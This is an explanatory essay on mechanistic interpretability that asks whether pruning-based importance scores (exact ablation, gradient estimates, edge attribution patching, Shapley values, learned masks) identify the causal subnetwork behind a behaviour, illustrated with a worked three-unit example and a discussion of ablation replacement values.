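# Do pruning-based importance scores identify the causal subnetwork for a behaviour?

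## What importance scores are for, and four claims they are used to support

An importance score estimates how much worse a neural network would do at a task without one of its parts. Engineers first used these scores to decide which parts to remove when they wanted a smaller network. Researchers who study the insides of networks now rank the parts by their importance for one behaviour, remove those at the top, and, when the behaviour fails, conclude that they have found the piece of the network that produces it. That conclusion can mean at least four different things, and whether it follows depends on which one is meant.

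### Networks, parts and behaviours

A neural network is a large arithmetic function built from simple elements called units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve to give a single output, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights by reducing the loss, a number that is larger the further the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

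Most language models and translation systems use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain attention heads as well as ordinary units. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text, with weights that depend on the text. Several heads run in parallel in a layer, and the layer adds their outputs, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution by multiplying its output by zero while leaving the other heads on.

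A "part" is whatever a given study scores and removes, which may be a single weight, a unit, a head, or an edge (a connection between two components). A behaviour is something the network does, defined by a set of inputs and a measure of success on them. A typical example, from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), is whether the network favours "is" over "are" after "The manager", and by how much. Ablation means switching off a part, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Pruning means removing many parts at once, chosen by a score or by a learned mask. A selected set of parts is a subnetwork, and researchers call it a circuit when they also specify the connections between the parts.

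Choosing which parts of a network to score assumes that its mechanisms line up with those parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that mechanisms do not in general line up with single neurons, heads or layers. A study that scores heads will return a list of heads even if the computation is spread across pieces of many heads.

### From smaller networks to explanations

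The idea goes back to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the "relevance" of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted this measure because weights alone can be a poor guide to what a unit does. A unit with large outgoing weights may have little effect if its contributions cancel out or go to units that are already at their limit. In one demonstration, they trained a small network with four inputs, the first of which was enough to determine the right answer. The second and third inputs still received sizeable weights (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for the first) because both were correlated with the answer. The first input's relevance was 5.36, while the others scored close to zero.

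They wanted to understand networks as well as shrink them, and thought a simple network that was right in 95% of cases might sometimes be preferable to a complex one that was always right. Another of their examples shows the drawback of that preference. A network had two hidden units, one handling a rule that covered fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs and the other handling the single exception. Their relevance estimates averaged 1.49 and 0.17 respectively. Pruning the second unit leaves a network that follows the rule but fails on the exception. The second unit's low score was correct, but it meant that the unit was rarely needed on these examples, not that it did nothing.

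Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied a similar idea to single weights in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), with more of an engineering purpose. Their "saliency" is the change in the training objective when a parameter is deleted, and they hoped that a network with fewer parameters would generalise better from limited data. They tested it on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. When they retrained after deletion, they could remove up to 1,500 of these with almost no change in performance on the training examples or on new ones. Random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The obvious check on this use of a score is whether the smaller network still recognises digits. If a weight's score is wrong, the engineer loses a little accuracy, but no one is misled about how the network works.

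Two studies of attention heads in 2019 shifted the emphasis. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from the encoder of a trained English-to-French translation system (the half that processes the source sentence). Only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those 8 improved it. They described the other heads as "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because when they removed heads from across the whole system together, in order of an importance score, they could remove only about 20% before quality visibly suffered. (The figure was 40% for BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.) They also found that the effects of removing each head correlated at above 0.5 across two datasets for the same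 task, and took this to suggest that the most important heads are "universally" important. The correlations support that claim across two translation test sets and across two sets of sentence pairs, but not across different tasks.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further and identified functions for the important heads. They ranked the 48 encoder heads of a translation system by their contribution to its predictions, then examined what the top-ranked heads attended to. Some put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others picked out a grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject, clearly more often than a guess from word position would. One head in the first layer favoured the rarest words in the sentence. The team then put an adjustable gate on every head, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training.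 On one English–Russian dataset, they could close 38 of the 48 gates and lose 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from a full-system score of about 30. The heads with recognisable functions were the last to be pruned, which the team took as direct confirmation of their importance.

They also report that the encoder's weights kept changing during pruning and that some functions moved between heads. Heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well, so the ten heads left at the end were not quite the same as in the original network. Their survival is good evidence about what is enough for a translation encoder to work, but weaker evidence about how the original encoder divided work among its heads.

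Later work has built on both the ranking and the assignment of roles. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into those that help a task, those that interfere with it and those that make no difference. The four heads whose removal improved the translations would fit the second group. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score individual weights. They note that people had mostly used pruning for efficiency or to change what a model does, and they propose using it to learn how the model works, much as researchers learn about the brain by studying patients with lesions.

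### Four claims

Suppose a researcher scores the parts of a network by their importance to some behaviour and selects the top few hundred. The claim that these parts are responsible for the behaviour could mean any of the following.

1. Necessity: removing the parts harms the behaviour.
2. Sufficiency: the parts produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.
3. Specificity: the parts serve this behaviour and little else.
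4. Uniqueness: no other set of parts would do as well.

The removal test checks whether the selected parts are necessary. The researcher removes them from the full network and measures the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the textbook definition that a component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. In practice, results are a matter of degree and apply to the set as a whole. If a network fails after losing three hundred parts, it needed at least some of them, but it may not have needed most.

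Sufficiency is tested the opposite way, with a keep-only test that removes everything except the selected parts. A set can pass the removal test and fail this one completely. Orgad and colleagues report that the model collapses when they keep only the weights they identified and set the rest to zero, because the parts that handle language in general are also needed. They therefore claim that the identified weights are necessary but not sufficient. Some studies use a gentler test under the same name. They run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the selected parts' activations from a run that had it, and see whether the behaviour appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends this procedure, although the rest of the network keeps running and the book's own definition of sufficiency requires that only the selected parts be active. Passing the copying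 test shows that the selected parts carry the deciding information, but not whether they could use it alone.

Showing that a part of the network is specific to one behaviour requires testing it on a second, because a part that every behaviour depends on will pass the removal test for each of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore compares how much performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed with how much it drops when the circuits of five other tasks are removed. In one family of models, a popular scoring method returned identical circuits for a logic task and a task of identifying who received something in a sentence.

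Calling a subnetwork "the circuit for" a behaviour implies that it is the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines uniqueness as failing when two different circuits each, on their own, keep task performance within a small tolerance of the full model's. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that this leaves the usual reading of a circuit under-determined, since preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit. Mozer and Smolensky found a simple case decades earlier. They trained networks to sort toy trains by seven features, then pruned the inputs down to two. Two different pairs of features were each enough, and all 100 runs ended on one pair or the other, so a single run would have given a correct answer without revealing the second pair.

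### What follows from an intervention

Ablation is still good evidence. A network can be treated as a complete causal graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and an ablation sets the value of one node. If the output changes, the ablation caused the change. Correlations can't establish this, and neuroscientists can rarely intervene so cleanly. The dispute is over whether what happens in the damaged network shows how the intact one works.

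Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the gap using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions: what goes together, what happens if one changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Ablating a circuit answers the second question for the chosen kind of ablation and the prompts tested, but it does not establish that the behaviour has a unique location. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. That seems right for verbs like "encodes", but a reader who takes the verb at face value is still misled.

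They are also stricter than most about necessity, which they place on the top rung. A part is necessary in their sense if, for a particular input, the output would have been different without it. Orgad and colleagues call their removal result necessity without applying this stricter standard. The disagreement is smaller for an artificial network, because a researcher can run the same input with and without the part and compare the outputs. Mueller makes a similar point about how easy counterfactuals are to obtain in these networks. A second run can't settle what "without it" should mean, or whether the result holds for inputs nobody tried. A necessity claim is sound as long as it states both the kind of removal and the inputs.

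The larger problem is inferring what a part does from the fact that it matters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call what a part does its causal role and the fact that it matters its causal relevance. In their example, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch breaks down the bird's song at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden loss had disrupted circuits downstream, so the first experiment alone would have overstated what the region itself does. The effect of an intervention always combines the part's own contribution with the response of everything around it.

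Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the same kind of experiment on the processor of an early games console, a system whose workings engineers know completely. In a simulation, they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped exactly one game, which could suggest that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading". The removal results and the selectivity across the three games were real, but the transistors implement small general operations such as addition, and testing a fourth game would probably have grouped them differently. They add that they might have learned more had they been able to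 make the chip repeat one simple operation, so the choice of behaviours was partly at fault.

Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so a test that removes one cause at a time would conclude that neither rock matters. When Mueller wrote, it was unclear how often large language models contain exact duplicates of this kind. When several components push in the same direction, their effects often add up, and then removing any one of them makes a visible difference. Mueller advised building small models with deliberate redundancy and testing methods on those first.

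### The three-unit example

Here is a model of that sort, small enough to check by hand. It has three units, A, B and C, each with an activation of 1, and two behaviours, T (the target) and U. For each behaviour, the model computes an amount of evidence, much like the score a network gives to the right answer. More evidence means a stronger behaviour.

Evidence for T = 2 × min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C

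Evidence for U = 3 × C

The term min(1, A + B) is A + B capped at 1. With all three units active, A + B is 2, so the term equals 1. The evidence for T is then 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the evidence for U is 3.

A and B duplicate each other, since either one is enough to reach the cap and the second adds nothing. C is shared between T and U, making a small contribution to T and supplying all of the evidence for U. The two formulas therefore show that T depends mainly on having A or B, and slightly on C.

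## How the scores are computed

In a real network, researchers can't work out how much each part matters from two formulas, so they estimate it from measurements taken while running the network. Their scoring rules differ in how much compute they need and what they assume, and they give conflicting results for A and B in the three-unit example.

The scores also differ in sign convention, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each paper uses. From here on, a positive score means that removing the part hurts the behaviour. If the measure is a loss, the score is the loss without the part minus the loss with it. If it is a measure of success, like the evidence for T, the subtraction is reversed. Orgad and colleagues multiply a weight by its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), so their negative scores mark the weights that support harmful answers. *Is Sycophancy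 a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses the same method with a minus sign in front, so its positive scores mark the supporting weights.

### Removing parts one at a time

The most direct rule is to remove a part, run the network on the scoring set and subtract:

score(i) = ℓ(network without i) − ℓ(full network)

Here ℓ is the loss averaged over the scoring examples. This score is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance. It involves no approximation, but it only describes the effect of removing one part from an otherwise complete network. It is also slow to compute, because every part needs its own pass through the scoring set. In a language model with eight billion weights, a researcher can switch off the thousand or so attention heads one by one in reasonable time, but not the individual weights.

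Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that exact edge scores take two model runs per edge per example. They computed these scores for only one task on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed ACDC, a search that tests edges one at a time and drops those that make too little difference. ACDC took more than five hours with 200 examples on the same model, while a method that estimates edge scores from gradients took 21 seconds.

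### Estimating removal from a slope

The gradient methods rest on a simple piece of calculus. Removing a weight w means changing it by −w. The gradient ∂ℓ/∂w gives the change in loss per unit change in the weight, for small changes. Multiplying the two gives the first-order estimate:

score(w) = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, computes this slope for every weight at once, so one forward and backward pass over the examples is enough to score billions of weights. The method assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight moves from its current value to zero.

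Training tends to break that assumption, because it stops where the slopes are close to zero. Take a loss of (w − 1)² with the weight at its best value, 1. The slope there is zero, so the estimated score is zero, but removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 1. Le Cun and colleagues therefore built Optimal Brain Damage on the second-order term, which measures curvature:

score(w) = ½ × w² × ∂²ℓ/∂w²

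In the example, the second derivative is 2 and the score is 1, which is exactly right. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had converged, so the first-order term was zero, and that the weights did not interact. They needed the second assumption because a full second-order estimate requires a number for every pair of weights, and even their network of 2,578 parameters has over three million pairs. Shapira and colleagues write out the pair terms that such shortcuts omit and point out that two weights with small scores can have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores may partly duplicate each other.

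Recent work on large models has gone back to the first-order rule, probably because a behaviour study uses a much narrower set of examples than training does. Training flattens the slope of the average loss over all the training data, but the slope for a given weight can still be steep on a narrower set, such as answers in which the model gives in to a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues also use the estimate only to choose weights, and they measure every reported effect in a model with those weights set to zero.

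### What the absolute value hides

SNIP, a pruning criterion from 2019, uses the same product but discards the sign:

score(w) = |w × ∂ℓ/∂w|

Ranking parts by absolute score makes sense for someone who wants a smaller network that behaves as before, since a weight should stay if removing it would change the loss a lot in either direction. It is a serious problem for someone looking for the parts that produce a behaviour, because it lists parts that support the behaviour together with parts that suppress it. Suppose the three-unit model had a fourth unit, D, which subtracted 1 from the evidence for T. Its signed score would be −1 and its absolute score 1, twice that of C. A researcher who removed the part with the highest absolute score would remove D, and the evidence for T would increase. Real networks also have such parts, like the four heads whose removal improved translation in Michel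 and colleagues' model.

For this reason, Orgad and colleagues keep the sign when they score weights for harmful answers, and they don't prune the weights that suppress those answers. They use absolute values for the preservation set, the examples of behaviour that should stay intact, because a change in either direction is unwelcome there.

Researchers can take the absolute value before or after averaging over examples, and the resulting scores can differ greatly. Suppose removing a weight would raise the loss by 2 on half the examples and lower it by 2 on the rest. Averaging first gives a score of 0, while taking the absolute value first gives 2. Shapira and colleagues take the absolute value first for their preservation scores, which protects weights of this kind. This method requires a separate gradient for each example, whereas a signed score needs only the gradient of the average loss.

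Absolute values are also standard in the search for circuits, where they are better justified. A circuit has to reproduce what the full network does, and if it leaves out parts that suppress a behaviour, it will produce that behaviour too strongly. An edge in such a circuit may be there because it suppresses the behaviour, so it is a mistake to read every edge as contributing to it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, bundles edges into groups and scores each group by the sum of its edges' absolute scores. A group with one edge at +3 and another at −3 gets a score of 6, although removing the whole group might change very little.

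### Weight size times input activation

Wanda, a popular method for compressing language models, does without gradients altogether. Its score for a weight is

score(w) = |w| × (size of the activation that the weight multiplies)

where the size is a norm taken over a sample of text. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, for example, used 300,000 tokens. The method then compares weights within each row of a weight matrix, which means among the inputs to one unit, and removes the lowest. Forward passes are all it needs.

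The score measures how much a weight contributes to the next unit, but not whether that unit's output affects the answer. Using it therefore assumes that large contributions are useful. Mozer and Smolensky's warning about large weights that cancel out applies here too. The score also has no sign, and the only way to direct it at a behaviour is to change the input text. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared ways of choosing features, which are learned units that researchers extract from a model's activations. Choosing by activation size alone did consistently worse than choosing by gradient-based attribution on both of its tasks. The choice of method mattered most when the budget was 200 features or fewer. At larger budgets the gradient and patching methods converged, presumably because a long enough list includes most of the important features in any order.

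### Edge attribution patching and integrated gradients

A researcher can also replace a part's output with its value on a different input. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, uses pairs of inputs that differ in the one respect that matters, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table" for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. It estimates what would happen if a single edge carried its value from the second, "corrupted" input while the network processed the first, "clean" one:

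score(e) = (a′ − a) · ∂ℓ/∂a

Here a is the activation on the edge for the clean input, and a′ is the activation for the corrupted input. If a′ is zero, this reduces to the first-order estimate, with an activation in place of a weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that scoring all the edges together takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

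EAP was faster than the five-hour search but less accurate in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where an earlier sentence has named Juana as the other person present. They cut every circuit to about 3.4% of the model's edges and measured how far its predictions diverged from the full model's, with 0 meaning identical. The circuit from EAP scored 3.47 and the one from the search scored 0.92. EAP did no better with 100,000 examples, scoring 3.78. The error therefore seems to come more from the straight-line assumption, or from ranking edges separately, than from a shortage of examples.

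EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, tries to repair the first of these. The slope at the clean input may be unrepresentative, for instance because a unit has already reached its limit there. EAP-IG takes the slope at several points on the way between the corrupted input and the clean one, and uses the average:

score(e) = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂ℓ/∂a over m points)

The number of backward passes grows with m, but the method still takes far less compute than removing the edges one by one. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two versions, one that blends the two inputs and one that blends the activations inside the network.

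Wu and colleagues found a flaw in the averaging, which gives every point the same weight even if most of the activation's change happens in one short stretch. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in the activation over that step. For example, suppose the output is the sum of two branches and the input x goes from 0 to 1. The first branch has an activation of x² and adds the square of that activation to the output. The second has an activation of x and adds 0.8 times that activation. Freezing the first branch at its starting value would lower the output by 1, and freezing the second would lower it by 0.8. Integrated gradients score the branches at 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses their order, while CEAP scores them at 1 and 0.8.

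Wu and colleagues proved that their rule always ranks additive branches like these by the size of their effect, and that integrated gradients do not always do so. This is relevant to transformers, which add the outputs of their heads together, but the proof does not cover the later layers that these sums pass through. When they redrew the examples used for scoring, CEAP's circuits were about as consistent with one another as EAP-IG's, or more so.

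### Shapley values

Exact removal and the simple slope estimates score a part while everything else is in place. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over many states of the network instead. Start with every part switched off, switch the parts on in a random order, and record how much performance improves when each one arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

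φ(i) = average over orders of [V(parts before i, plus i) − V(parts before i)]

V is a measure of success, such as accuracy, and doesn't need to have a gradient. A part's score is positive if it helps and negative if it interferes.

Doing this exactly means testing every subset of the parts. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the method to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ten times as much text. Each model has 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so they sampled random orders and took two shortcuts from earlier work. They stopped recording a head's contributions in an order once fewer than half the heads were left on, and they stopped sampling a head altogether when they were 90% confident of whether its value was above or below zero. Both shortcuts are sensible ways to reduce computation,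 but they affect what the values mean. The first leaves out the most heavily damaged states of the network. The second determines a value's sign but leaves its size uncertain, and a ranking depends on size.

Fekete and Bjerva scored the heads on 67 grammatical constructions, testing whether the model could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and grouped the constructions by the similarity of their head values. They then switched off the top ten heads for one construction and measured the damage to performance on others. In three of the six BERT groups they compared, the damage was significantly greater for constructions in the same group than for those outside it. This happened in only two of 125 random groupings. The other three groups, including one on quantifiers, showed no clear difference. The head values are therefore informative about which constructions share heads, at least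 for some parts of grammar.

### The three-unit example, scored

In the three-unit example, the evidence for T is 2 × min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C, which equals 2.5 when all units are on.

Exact removal sets each unit to zero in turn and scores it by the resulting drop in evidence. Without A, the evidence is 2 × min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.5 = 2.5, so A scores 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, and B scores 0 by the same calculation. Without C, the evidence is 2, so C scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

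The first-order estimate multiplies each activation by the slope of the evidence with respect to that activation. With both A and B on, their sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either one does not change the evidence. Their slopes are 0, and each scores 1 × 0 = 0. The slope for C is 0.5, so C scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding the second-order terms, including the one for the pair A and B, would still leave A and B at 0, because the evidence stays constant when both change slightly.

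A unit's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the units can arrive. A comes before B in three of them (ABC, ACB and CAB) and adds 2 each time. In the other three (BAC, BCA and CBA), B has already filled the cap and A adds 0. A's value is therefore (2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1. B's value is also 1. C adds 0.5 in every order, so its value is 0.5.

Integrated gradients happen to agree with Shapley values here. The method raises all three units together from 0 to 1. The slope for A is 2 until the units reach 0.5, when A + B hits the cap, and 0 after that. The average slope is 1 and A's activation changes by 1, so A's score is 1. The methods agree only because B rises along with A. If A rose alone while B stayed on, the slope would be 0 throughout.

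| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, all units moving together | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All of these scores are correct for what they measure. Removing A from the intact model does no harm, so its removal score is zero, even though A plays a part in T. The Shapley values divide the credit for 2 units of evidence equally between A and B, but A's value of 1 does not predict the harm from removing A. The choice of score also determines what a researcher studies next. Exact removal ranks C first, although C contributes mostly to U.

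### Learned masks

Instead of scoring parts separately, a researcher can train a gate on each one and let the training decide which to close. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, put gates on whole blocks, on heads and on single neurons at the same time. A gate m, between 0 and 1, mixes a part's clean and corrupted activations:

h = m × h(clean) + (1 − m) × h(corrupted)

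Training then adjusts the gates to minimise

(1 − λ) × (divergence from the full model + task error) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

During training, the gate values are sampled from a distribution with much of its probability at exactly 0 and exactly 1. Most gates therefore end up nearly open or nearly shut, and the researcher rounds the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues do something similar with edges while keeping the model's weights frozen, whereas Voita and colleagues let the weights keep changing.

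Because the gates train together, the method can account for interactions that separate scores miss. In the comparison above, Bhaskar and colleagues' masks diverged from the full model by only 0.25. Training took 46 minutes, far longer than EAP took with 200 examples. With 100,000 examples, training the masks was faster than EAP because the number of training steps stayed the same.

A gate's value depends on λ and on the other gates, so it is not an importance score in the earlier sense. In the three-unit example, let the training loss be the missing evidence for T plus λ for each open gate. The best solution keeps C and either A or B when λ is 0.1, but only A or only B when λ is 1. In both cases, chance decides which of the two duplicates gets a 1 and which gets a 0. The penalty also sets the balance between size and accuracy. On the sentence-completion task, Haider and colleagues removed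 76% of GPT-2's heads and half of its other main blocks, and the remaining circuit still got 96% of answers right. However, its predictions diverged from the model's by 0.47, compared with 0.17 for the larger circuit from Bhaskar and colleagues' method.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains masks for a single prediction on a single prompt, such as the word "her" after "The princess lost". The training includes an adversarial step because it can also find solutions that the network does not itself use.

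### Scores for compression and scores for a behaviour

The same formula can be used to compress a model or to find a circuit, depending on the examples. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use a score called relevance. They compute it backwards from the output, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's sum. When they compute relevance on general text such as Wikipedia and remove the lowest-scoring weights, they get a smaller model. When they compute it on examples of one task, the weights that remain after pruning are their candidate circuit for that task. To correct an unwanted behaviour such as toxic answers, they compare scores from general text with scores from examples of the behaviour, then remove the weights that matter mainly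 for the behaviour.

The main difference between using importance scores to compress a network and using them to study a behaviour is which errors matter. Compression removes the lowest-scoring weights, so a useless weight with a high score only takes up space. A researcher studying a behaviour starts from the highest-scoring weights, and would wrongly include that weight in the account of the mechanism. A good record in compression is therefore evidence that a method's low scores are right, but rather weak evidence about its high ones.

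Borobia and colleagues tested a version of the idea that whatever survives compression is what the network depends on. They used three small language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one autoencoder on each original model and one on a copy with 30% of its weights pruned by Wanda, then matched the features of the two dictionaries by direction. They classed the 100 best-matched features as robust and the 100 worst-matched as fragile. They then set each feature to zero and measured how far the model's prediction of the next token shifted, averaged over 64 passages.

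The robust features were no more important than the fragile ones. In the original models, removing a robust feature shifted the prediction by an average of 0.695 in Gemma 3, 0.907 in Gemma 2 and 0.497 in Llama, compared with 0.696, 0.896 and 0.498 for a fragile feature. The gap was at most 1.2% in the original models and 0.6% in the pruned ones. Rarer features survived more often. After pruning removed the smallest 30% of weights from Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

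The null result doesn't support the idea that survivors are important, but it is probably not strong evidence against it either. To remove a feature, Borobia and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature, and their autoencoders missed 36% to 41% of the variation in the original models' activations. This reconstruction error alone would shift the prediction, and by the same amount whichever feature was removed. In Gemma 3 only 64 of 9,216 features are active on any one token, so an average shift of 0.7 from removing a single feature is hard to explain in any other way. If most of the shift is reconstruction error, it could hide a real difference between the groups. The dictionaries were also unstable. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features by the same matching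 test.

### Noise from small scoring sets

A score is an average over examples, and the effect of removing a part can vary a great deal from one example to the next. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues treat scoring as a statistical estimation problem. They computed exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 Small and found that the scores varied widely across inputs of the same kind. EAP's approximation added more noise. A ranking from a small sample will therefore be partly due to chance even if the formula is exact, and a faster formula is likely to make this worse.

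Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, build a remedy into their method, Causal Attribution Pruning. The method is for compression, but its head scores are exact removals on a chosen kind of task. They take 128 or 256 problems from each of three sets, covering school mathematics, multi-step common-sense questions and school science. They switch off one head at a time and record the rise in loss. To limit the noise, they split the problems into three or five separate subsets, compute the score on each and take the median. (Their printed formula subtracts the intact model's loss twice, but this shifts every head's score equally and a later rescaling cancels it.)

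Sheth and colleagues chose the median because removing a head occasionally makes the loss jump on a few examples. If three subsets gave a head scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median would be 0.03 but the mean would be 0.15, which would place the head among the important ones because of one subset. Whether that is an error depends on what the scores are for. The jump could be a fluke, or the head could be essential for a rare type of problem, like the exception-handling unit in Mozer and Smolensky's network. The median ignores the jump in either case. Sheth and colleagues report that three subsets gave noticeably more stable rankings than one, that five added little, and that means gave less stable rankings than medians. They give no figures and describe these checks as directional.

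To prune, they rescale the head scores to run from 1 to 10 and multiply each weight's size by the score of its head. Weights outside the attention heads get their layer's average score, which is a guess at their importance. With 20% of the weights removed, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% after pruning with Wanda and 81.1% for the intact model. The choice of scoring examples contributed to this result, since accuracy on science and mathematics tended to be lower when they scored the heads on Wikipedia text. With 50% removed, the guessed scores caused the model's general ability to predict text to collapse.

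The mathematics results suggest that the evaluation can be noisy too. Wanda's accuracy was 59.5% with 10% of the weights removed and 72.1% with 20% removed. Removing more weights is unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic, so a gap of about ten points between two methods on this test may be noise.

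## What removal does to a network: replacement values, backups and joint effects

The layers after a disabled head still receive something from it, even if only a row of zeros, and they respond to it. The measured harm from removing a part therefore depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network reacts, as well as on what the part was doing. The scoring rules above instead assume that a part can simply be absent.

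### Replacement values

The simplest replacement value is zero. It is the obvious choice for single weights, because a weight of zero is the same as no connection, but it is more arbitrary for units and heads. If a unit's output always lies between 5 and 7, the next layer never receives a zero from it during training, and that layer's weights adjust to an input of about 6. Setting the unit to zero removes both the variation, which may carry information about the input, and the constant 6, which carries none. Zeroing a weight similarly removes its average contribution to the next unit along with the part that varies.

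Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average over a set of inputs, which keeps the constant component of the output and removes its variation. Resample ablation uses the part's output on another input, picked at random. A more controlled version, used in edge attribution patching, takes the output from an input that differs only in the respect under study, so it removes only what distinguishes the two inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using a constant fitted so that the network performs as well as it can without the part.

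The choice of replacement value affects what a result means. In the indirect-object task, the standard test case, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once, here Mary. Researchers count the answer as correct if the model gives that name a higher probability than the repeated one. The model has to work out that a name should come next, and then which name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero as the replacement value for finding the parts behind both steps. They recommend the mean for studying only the choice between names, because an average over similar sentences still carries the information that a name comes next.

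Any of these replacement values can also introduce errors of its own. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which loses the information the part carried about the current input, from spoofing, in which the replacement value inserts false information. Later layers may then treat the input as a different one, or the false information may contradict what the other parts carry and put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Zero can do this if the part's output is never near zero. An average can do it too, if the output is always either high or low and the average falls in between. A value from another input is one the part really produces, but it may not fit with the other parts' outputs. For example, one head might carry the name Gary while every other head carries John.

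### The three-unit example with different replacements

In the three-unit example, the evidence for T is 2 × min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C. Zeroing A and B together removes 2 of the 2.5 units of evidence. If A and B each have an average activation of 0.6 over the scoring set, replacing both with that average leaves the evidence unchanged, because min(1, 1.2) = 1. A researcher would therefore conclude that the pair is essential to T when using zero as the replacement value, but irrelevant when using the mean.

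Suppose A and B are both 1 on six of ten inputs and both 0 on the other four, while C is always 1. The intact model's evidence for T is then 2.5 on the six inputs and 0.5 on the four. With the mean in place, it is 2.5 on all ten. The damaged model can no longer tell the two kinds of input apart, which was the pair's function, but a researcher who tests only on inputs where T should occur will not notice.

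| Replacement for A and B | Evidence where both should be 1 | Evidence where both should be 0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Mean (0.6 each) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Both values from a random input | 2.5 or 0.5 | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1.92 |
| Fitted constant (0.3 each) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.96 |

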